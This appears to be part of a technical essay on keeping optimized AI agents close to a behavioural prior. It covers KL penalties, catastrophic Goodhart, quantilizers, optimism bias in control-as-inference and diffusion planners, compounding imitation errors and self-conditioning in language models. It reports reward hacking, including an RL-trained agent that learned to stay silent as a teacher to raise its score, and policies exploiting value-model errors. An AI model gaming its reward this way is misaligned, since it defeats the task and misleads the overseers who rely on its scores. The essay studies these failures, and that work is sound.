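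The 10-nat result also suggests that the agent moved further from real teachers than from the model. If the model described real conversations accurately, 10 nats of divergence could make a behavior certain only if it appeared in at least 1 in 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you," but this is a judgment, since they had no record of real teachers to compare against.

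The experiment supports the claim that an agent can diverge from the prior once to enter a simple pattern and then continue it with little further divergence. It does not test whether high-scoring behavior is usually simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The reward was also a poor measure of good teaching, so the fall in quality is less surprising than how few nats of divergence it took.

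### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose solving this with a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 0.8 to sending a report, 0.2 to waiting and 0 to deleting the backups, and another assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The imitator's probabilities are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator asks a person what to do.

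If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. A KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person, and anything the person would never do stays impossible. Keeping more hypotheses makes it more likely that the set includes the correct one, but it also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

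Under the theory, the chance of a request falls toward zero over time, because the sum of its cube over all future steps is finite. There could still be many requests. A chance that falls as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far, meets this condition but produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a large language model, because the ideal version would take an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models could all miss the same possibility. They also accept that avoiding everything people might never do would limit how far an agent could surpass people.

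### When rare errors are enormous

A small limit on KL divergence can also fail because of errors in the value model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned score as the true value plus an error, and asks how often the error is very large. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth is an example, since a few people have thousands of times the average. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution such as the bell curve.

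If the value model scores some outputs t points too high, and the agent produces them in a fraction 10/t of episodes, they add 10 points to the average score for any t. Under the prior, such outputs have probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Size of the error, t | Share of episodes | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
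| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a light tail, the same gain always requires about 10 nats of divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence approaches zero as the agent looks for larger and rarer errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the prior. Such a policy behaves like the prior in nearly every episode, so the true value may not improve at all. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

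The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the true value without limit, provided it has no upper bound. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

They also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small public reward models. They tested one of them on text written by a chat model, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for extreme inputs also found no way to raise the average score much with little divergence. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

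These reward models therefore appeared light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist near the prior, and training may find a different policy. Designers can prevent this failure by capping the score. The risk is greater if the score includes a quantity that is heavy-tailed in the world, such as profit.

### How few tokens carry a change

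Training can greatly change a model's results while leaving most of its token choices unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other teams had trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method.

At each token of a trained model's answers, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that model's probabilities and the original's. This symmetric relative of KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was largest near the beginning of an answer, where the approach is set, but individual answers varied widely.

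To find out whether the remaining positions mattered, Meng and colleagues let the original model write answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Where the two models disagreed strongly, they took the next token from the trained model instead, up to a fixed number of times. A small share of substituted tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy:

| Trained version and test | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
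|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 | 1.5% | 5% | over 14% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |

The reverse exchange was just as effective. Replacing about 5% of the SimpleRL model's tokens on AIME 2024 with tokens from the original model lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

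The trained models rarely favored tokens that were unlikely under the original model. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's top token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens had a probability below 1% in the original model. A filter that blocked tokens below that threshold would have allowed nearly all of the change.

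As in the 100-step proof, many individually likely tokens can add up to a large divergence. Making 38 replacements certain when each had a one-in-five probability requires about 61 nats, which a limit on total divergence could detect. Accuracy rose gradually as Meng and colleagues substituted more tokens, so the improvement came from many small decisions rather than a single switch like the teacher's silence.

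The preference for likely tokens depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a model alongside a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. When the model reaches the right answer by a different route, training strengthens the tokens that were less likely under the informed copy. On 30 hard problems, this method made tokens with an original probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 22.5% on AIME 2024, against 15.0% with standard training. Standard training mostly reordered likely tokens, as Meng and colleagues had found.

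Kim and colleagues also tested whether some positions are more decisive than others by inserting the words "Wait, let me reconsider" into answers to hard problems. In the model before this training, inserting them where the model differed most from its informed copy corrected wrong answers twice as often as inserting them at a random position.

### Capping every probability

Because KL divergence is an average, small changes elsewhere can offset a large increase in the probability of one action. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits the increase for each action separately (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the prior's actions by expected value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its prior probability.

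A top-1% quantilizer cannot make any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the prior. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from following the prior, even if the value model ranks the harmful actions first. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the prior is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. An agent limited only to that same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 1 in 10,000.

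*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states when this guarantee is the best available. Suppose the value model misses some harms, but their average under the prior is at most k. The expected harm from them under a quantilizer is then at most k/q. If missed harms can be arbitrarily large and missed benefits are limited, no other strategy that draws on the prior's actions can guarantee better results, because all the hidden harm could lie in an action that the strategy makes more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior.

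The post *when to use quantilization* applies the same reasoning to agents that maximize V(a) + λ · log p(a), the value plus a bonus for being likely under the prior. Such an agent chooses a single action. When there are many possible actions, the chosen one may be extremely rare under the prior, and nothing limits how much hidden harm it could cause. A tilted distribution approaches the same behavior as β falls.

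The guarantee disappears if missed benefits can also be unlimited, because a quantilizer might avoid actions that prevent disasters. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, such as one for leaning forward instead of hopping along. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer was clearly better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied.

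A quantilizer's behavior also depends on which actions are common under its prior. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a powerful optimizer if that step is rare under the prior. But the step might be common under a prior based on software engineers, since running optimization programs is part of their job.

### Repeating the cap at every step

The factor of 100 applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses a plan for the whole episode from the top 1%, it multiplies the risk of any harm by at most 100. If it chooses from the top 1% at each of ten steps, the limit is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which offers no useful protection. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a 1-in-100 chance under the prior. People would almost never complete the sequence, but if the value model ranks the next action in the sequence first at every step, the agent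 completes it every time.

To keep the total factor at 100 over ten steps, an agent can multiply an action's probability by at most 1.58 at each step, which means choosing from the top 63% of actions. Over 1,000 steps, it could avoid only about the worst 0.5% of actions at each step, so it would behave almost exactly like the prior. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games.

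Choosing whole plans avoids this problem. An agent could draw about 100 complete plans from the prior, simulate each one and carry out the best. But the cap limits unusual successes as strictly as unusual harms. If the chance of finding a cure for a disease is one in a billion per episode under the prior, it is at most one in 10 million under a top-1% quantilizer. Running more episodes raises the chance of finding the cure, but also the chance of causing harm. Over a million episodes, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the prior could occur about 100 times, compared with about once under plain imitation.

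Designers can also limit results instead of actions, by capping how much more often the agent reaches any state of the world than the prior would. In a small environment with fully known rules, a computer can efficiently find the best policy under this limit. In an open environment, designers would first have to estimate how often ordinary human actions lead to each state, which depends on how the world responds.

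## An agent chooses its actions but not the world's response

An image sampler sets every pixel, so it can change any part of the picture to match the target. A trajectory contains both an agent's actions and the world's responses, but the agent sets only the actions. Using the same formula to tilt whole trajectories toward good outcomes changes the probabilities of both, so an agent that follows the result acts as if favorable responses were more likely than they are.

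The planner that the analogy's defenders proposed has this flaw wherever the world is unpredictable, because its scoring function guides it toward trajectories that score well, including those that do so by chance.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a probability of one half under the prior. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 4 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, so its expected value is −8.6. Tilting trajectories at β = 1 gives:

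| Trajectory | Prior | Payoff | Prior × exp(payoff) | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | about 33% |
| Gamble and win | 0.05 | 4 | 2.73 | about 67% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.45 | −10 | 0.00002 | about 0.0005% |

An agent that samples its actions from this tilted distribution gambles about 67% of the time. In that distribution, the gamble almost always wins and the average payoff is 3.0. In the real environment, the gamble still loses nine times in ten, so the agent averages −5.4. Without guidance, it would gamble half the time and average −3.8, so guidance lowers its average payoff even though every score was correct.

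Tilting actions by their expected value gives the safe action a weight of exp(1), or 2.7, and the gamble a weight of exp(−8.6), or 0.0002. The agent then gambles about 0.007% of the time.

Trajectory tilting exponentiates each payoff before averaging over chance outcomes, so a win gets a weight of 54.6 and a loss gets almost none. Action tilting averages the payoffs first. As a result, trajectory tilting favors the gamble whenever the chance of winning is above about 5%, while action tilting favors it only above 79%. Stronger guidance makes trajectory tilting worse, and at β = 0.5 the agent gambles 98% of the time.

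The KL penalty does not prevent this. The tilted distribution diverges from the prior by about 1.6 nats, of which 1.54 come from changing the gamble's odds, which the agent cannot do, and only 0.06 from changing its choice of action.

### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this optimism to how control-as-inference poses the problem. The method adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which marks the step as optimal with probability exp(reward). Subtracting a constant from every reward keeps this probability at most 1. The method then infers which trajectory probably occurred, given that every step was optimal.

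Let s be the state of the world, a an action and r the reward. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability that the world moves to state s′ after the action. Bayes' rule then gives

t(trajectory) ∝ P(s₁) · Π [ p(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ] · exp(Σ r(sₜ,aₜ))

This is the tilted distribution at β = 1, with the total reward as the score. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely under the prior, and notes that the reward can include any other prior.

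To choose an action, the agent works backward from the last step. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where the average runs over the possible next states. Levine calls this rule "peculiar", because one very good outcome can dominate it even when the likely outcomes are terrible. For the gamble, the rule gives log(0.1·e⁴ + 0.9·e⁻¹⁰), or about 1.7, which is higher than the safe action's 1.

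Conditioning on a good result also changes the dynamics themselves:

P(s′|s,a, optimal) ∝ P(s′|s,a) · exp(V(s′))

The gamble's chance of winning rises from 10% to 99.999%. Levine interprets the method as letting the agent control the world, with only a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal.

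If each action has only one possible result, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the error disappears. This is why the tilted distribution works for a language model writing a single text. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* explains that choosing a token has only one possible result, because the model adds it to the text. Once the model has to wait for a customer's reply or a search result, the trajectory contains text the model did not write.

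### Holding the dynamics fixed

The earlier proof that the tilted distribution is optimal let the agent choose any distribution over trajectories. Levine's repair restricts the choice to distributions that an agent could actually produce, which combine a policy π with the true dynamics:

q(trajectory) = P(s₁) · Π [ π(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ]

Dividing q by the prior over trajectories cancels the first state and the dynamics. The penalty therefore applies only to actions, and the objective becomes

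J(π) = E[ Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) − β · Σ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ p(·|sₜ)) ]

Working backward again gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β · log Σ p(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp[ (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ]

The exponential now appears only in the sum over actions, which the agent chooses. We take an ordinary average over the world's responses, so the gamble's value is −8.6. The last line has the same form as the guided policies of Lu and colleagues, which tilt the probabilities of single actions.

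Levine finds the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it abandons the simple idea of conditioning on success. But it is a standard approximation that picks the achievable distribution closest to the tilted one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference and recommends the same correction.

Another fix is to tilt whole policies. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return, so it averages over luck before applying the exponential. For a single decision like the gamble, this gives the same probabilities as tilting actions. The two methods can differ when an agent returns to the same state, because a policy drawn at the start commits the agent to one action there, while an agent that tilts actions draws again on each visit.

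### Diffuser

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the planner that most directly copies image guidance. Diffuser represents a plan as a grid in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. The grid starts as noise, and the diffusion model denoises all the columns together because an early step may depend on a later goal. A second network predicts the plan's total reward, and its gradient adjusts the states as well as the actions. Diffuser fixes the first state to the agent's current state, carries out the first action and then plans again.

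Janner and colleagues justify the guidance with Levine's model and assume that each action has only one possible result. Steering the states is then harmless, because an agent that takes the actions in a realistic plan will reach the planned states.

Diffuser worked well in simulations. In three mazes where a reference expert scores 100, it scored between 114 and 123, while the best alternative scored between 35 and 59. On block-stacking tasks, Diffuser averaged 54, against 8 for the best alternative. It could also combine pieces of its training data, producing V-shaped paths after training only on straight ones.

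For the mazes, Diffuser fixed the start and the goal and filled in the path between them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. The agent then followed the path without replanning. In a maze with unpredictable doors, fixing the goal this way would mean assuming that the right doors open.

Replanning after every action helps an agent recover from a surprise, but it cannot undo the first action. In the example, the agent would replan only after losing 10. More recent planners often still assume deterministic dynamics. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), for instance, includes this assumption in its problem definition.

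### Asking for results that depend on luck

Many people who became rich overnight had bought a lottery ticket, but buying one is a poor way to get rich. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) found that return-conditioned agents such as Decision Transformer can similarly mistake lucky actions for good ones. These agents learn to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward that followed. To use one, an operator requests a high reward and the agent takes the action it predicts.

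Their simplest test has three actions, all equally common in the data. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. An agent that copies those proportions earns an average of −0.17. More data would not improve this result, because the proportions are already correct.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and part of the data came from a player that always used that column. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 in every test.

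| Test | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Their discussion gives a much lower figure for Decision Transformer in Connect Four, an average of at most 0.2. In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did not improve with twenty times as much data, five million steps in total.

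Conservative Q-learning trains a value model to make deliberately cautious estimates. Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help a network predict the world's next state. Each group then represents a way of acting, with good and bad luck in realistic proportions. ESPER labels every trajectory with its group's average reward, so the operator requests an average reward instead of the reward of a single trajectory.

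A theorem supports this design. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned agent can reliably achieve a requested result if and only if knowing the result in advance would not change predictions of how the world responds. The average payoff of gambling meets this condition, but a winning payoff does not, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. However, ESPER needs a good model of the dynamics, and Paster and colleagues warn that its groups may be wrong where such a model can't be learned.

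### When conditioning on success is safe

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if success is a yes-or-no event that matches the real objective, an agent that exactly copies the actions from successful trajectories never succeeds less often than before. The agent "cannot re-create the luck" in those trajectories, but better actions still appear more often among the successes. The improvement can be small, however. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, copying the successes raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

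Russo extends the result to graded payoffs by rescaling them to between 0 and 1 and treating each as a probability of success. In the gamble example, the safe payoff becomes 0.79, a win becomes 1 and a loss becomes 0. Copying the successes then reduces gambling from 50% to 11%.

This result seems to support the analogy at a guidance weight of 1, which is equivalent to conditioning on success. But image generators usually need much higher weights, and the original inference was about strong guidance. A weight of 10 raises each trajectory's success probability to the tenth power, which reduces 0.79 to 0.09 for the safe action but leaves 1 unchanged for a win. The agent then gambles 53% of the time, more than it did without guidance, because strong guidance favors a rare perfect outcome over a reliable good one.

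Setting a high threshold for success has the same effect. If only payoffs above 1 count as success, every success in the example is a winning gamble, so the agent always gambles. Russo studied 100 options, where one reliably pays about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold at first favored the reliable option. Beyond a certain point, it favored the most volatile options, and performance fell below the starting level.

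### Diffusion planners in uncertain settings

*Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that look for hidden targets with noisy sensors. When Banerjee and Schneider trained a Diffuser-style model to generate the robot's future beliefs and actions together, it produced plans with unrealistically favorable observations, which they call "optimism bias". The robot searched badly because these plans left out the uncertainty that makes searching useful. Their alternative generates only actions, given the robot's current beliefs, and guides them with an estimate of expected reward. In training, that estimate averages over possible target locations and sensor readings. The method recovered the targets more often than standard offline reinforcement learning and needed less computation than tree search.

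*DPDP* (2026) adds a value model to a diffusion planner for a related reason: a sampled plan is only one possible continuation of its first action, so a high return for the plan does not estimate that action's expected value. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) predicts a range of returns for each candidate plan and has a single setting that makes the planner seek, avoid or ignore risk. The designer can therefore choose the appetite for risk, which would otherwise be a side effect of the formula.

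Self-driving cars face this problem in traffic, where other drivers respond to what the car does. *JPPD* (2026) samples the car's path jointly with the movements of everything around it, then selects among complete futures. Unlike a fixed forecast, this captures how others might react. But if the selector scores each future separately, it can choose one in which the car pushes ahead and everyone else happens to yield. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) avoids this by applying Levine's repair: it predicts many responses to each possible path and averages the cost over them.

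### What the repair requires

Image guidance also has to account for how the picture might turn out. The exact guidance that Lu and colleagues derived is the logarithm of an average exponential over the possible finished pictures, the same expression Levine calls peculiar. It is correct for pictures because the sampler also guides the later steps and can bring about the good result that the expression relies on. An agent that gambles can't make the gamble win through its later actions.

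The repair therefore keeps the tilted distribution but needs an estimate of each action's long-run value, averaged over everything that might follow, which image guidance does not need. A diffusion model can help with this estimate if it predicts the world's responses without guidance. The agent can then fix an action, sample many responses to it and average their scores.

This removes the error completely where the dynamics are known, as in a board game with dice. A learned model can also be good enough. In the gamble example, the agent would favor the gamble only if it estimated the 10% chance of winning at above 79%.

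Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose an action yields a reward of 2, except once in 100,000 times, when the reward is −1,000,000. Its expected value is about −8, but a record of 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. An agent that learns from a record with no disaster will estimate the action's value as 2 and prefer it to a certain reward of 1, even if the agent averages over luck exactly as Levine's repair requires.

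## Small errors compound over long tasks

Even without bad luck, an agent can take a slightly wrong step. In a long task, its next step then starts from a situation the right step would have avoided. The behavioral prior and the value model both learned from situations people got into, so both become less reliable as the agent moves away from those situations.

Errors have less chance to compound in an image sampler, because it takes a fixed number of steps and was trained on every noise level along the way. It produces a single picture, which the user can delete if it is bad.

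Samplers do accumulate some error. In sampling, unlike in training, the noisy image comes partly from the network's own earlier estimates, so a poor estimate makes the next input slightly different from those the network was trained on. Fresh noise partly covers these errors, and the network can then remove them along with the noise. Very strong guidance can overwhelm this correction, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' examples of guided samples that ended up outside the data.

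Whether errors build up depends on what each step does to the errors already there. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by k:

| Effect on earlier errors | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them (k = 0.9) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Leaves them alone (k = 1) | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Magnifies them (k = 1.1) | 0.16 | about 1,400 |

A well-tuned image sampler is usually closest to the first row. An agent may be in any of the three, depending on its task.

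### The square of the horizon

The best-known result on this problem concerns behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's next action from recordings. Suppose the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

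One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can affect. For example, a car might have a 0.001 chance of leaving the road at each step. The expert never left the road, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the car incurs a penalty of 1 at every step from then on. The average total penalty is 4.9 over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000 steps. If the car could return to the road immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

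A KL penalty does not stop small errors from compounding, because an agent that copies the prior exactly incurs no penalty, even in states that the prior's training data does not cover.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects data in the situations the learner reaches. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's recordings. The policy acts, and the expert labels each situation the policy visits with the right action. Engineers add these labels to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat.

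The bound on the extra cost then becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert driver can return to the road within five steps, u is about 5. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 5. The bound for plain behavior cloning is 1,000, which is as bad as failing at every step.

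If nobody can undo a mistake, u may be as large as the horizon T, and the bound again grows with T². Expert correction therefore helps most where errors are reversible. The guarantee also requires many rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT, and a policy that can imitate the expert in all the situations collected.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In both tasks, the expert knew what to do after a mistake. An agent that pursues a plan no person has tried may reach situations where no expert knows what to do.

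### When a longer task is no harder to imitate

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the penalty for long horizons can disappear even without expert correction. Older analyses count how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. This paper instead studies training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to train language models on text.

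Over a whole recording, this loss is the sum of the losses at each step. A low total therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the recording. Suppose there are N candidate policies, n recordings and a total reward between 0 and R. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's expected shortfall is at most about

R · log(N) / n

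The formula for the shortfall does not include the number of steps. With 1,000 candidates and 690 recordings, the shortfall is about 1% of R, ignoring a constant factor, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. Longer recordings contain more evidence about the expert, which makes up for the extra chances to err.

The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. The same policy must also apply at every step, because otherwise there is more to learn as the task gets longer. Finally, the range of the total reward, R, must stay fixed, as it does when a task is graded only pass or fail at the end. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the horizon and so does the shortfall.

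People often act differently in the same situation, which makes imitation harder. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's actions vary and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the horizon. It grows only linearly if the expert can recover from mistakes.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen in longer episodes, after adjusting for their larger total reward. Small tests with generated text gave similar but less clear results.

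These findings weaken the claim that any imitator must drift away from human behavior over a long task, but they apply only to the behavioral prior. Once a value model steers the agent toward actions that people rarely take, the agent reaches situations with few recorded examples, and the bound no longer applies. The bound also assumes recordings of complete tasks, which designers cannot collect for projects longer than any person has carried out.

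### Continuous actions

An imitator that chooses among words can match the expert exactly most of the time, but one that sets a robot's steering angle is nearly always off by a tiny amount. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system where disturbances fade exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and without any control input.

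Their main theorem assumes that the imitator learns only from recordings and is not given the rules for how the system responds to its actions. It also assumes that the imitator's policy is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some noise that does not depend on the state.

The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The recordings do not show which system the imitator is controlling. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would keep either system steady but would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well will therefore destabilize one of the systems, and its errors then grow as in the last row of the first table.

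More complex policies, including diffusion policies, can avoid this result. In a simulation of a difficult case, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time instead of one. This is a real but modest advantage of diffusion models for agents. Random inputs, or no inputs, caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy because their errors did not accumulate.

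Sufficiently varied recordings can also keep errors from growing exponentially, because they show the expert correcting small deviations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

### How much repair is worth

Language agents choose among discrete tokens, so they avoid the exponential case, but they may take thousands of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. When p is 0.999, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 37%.

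Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate that the chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improvements in reliability that look negligible on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

Detecting and repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. Starting from 99.9% reliability per step:

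| Share of errors repaired | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Irreversible errors limit these success rates. If an agent makes an error on one step in 1,000, and one error in ten cannot be undone, it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an irreversible error at each step. Even if it repairs every other error, its success rate can be at most about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Checks can reduce irreversible errors only if they happen before the agent acts.

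### Models that continue their own mistakes

The formula assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn the prompt gave a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions.

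All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance, so its accuracy fell as the task went on.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect when the history was correct, got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation, which is another mistake when the history is full of them.

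This is a serious difference from image sampling, where the prior tends to pull a flawed, half-finished picture back toward realistic ones. A prior over text favors whatever fits the record so far, including its errors. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the same tendency helped the model playing a teacher stay silent, since a few blank lines made further blank lines likely.

An agent's conduct might drift in the same way, with one shortcut in its record making the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues' main experiment involved only arithmetic, but they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one where an agent shops on a website. They connect the effect to earlier research in which larger models' personalities shifted more during long conversations.

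The effect is avoidable. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly instead of continuing the pattern, or their earlier answers may not have affected them because their past reasoning was no longer in the context. Deleting old turns helped models that did not reason, but telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

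Reasoning models could also take many more steps in one turn. Of three 2025 models, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If the first explanation for the Qwen3 result is right, training stopped self-conditioning by weakening the influence of the prior, and the analogy relies on the prior for safety.

### How long a task agents can complete

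METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

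By May 2026, the best agents had outgrown METR's set of tasks, which gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

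The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

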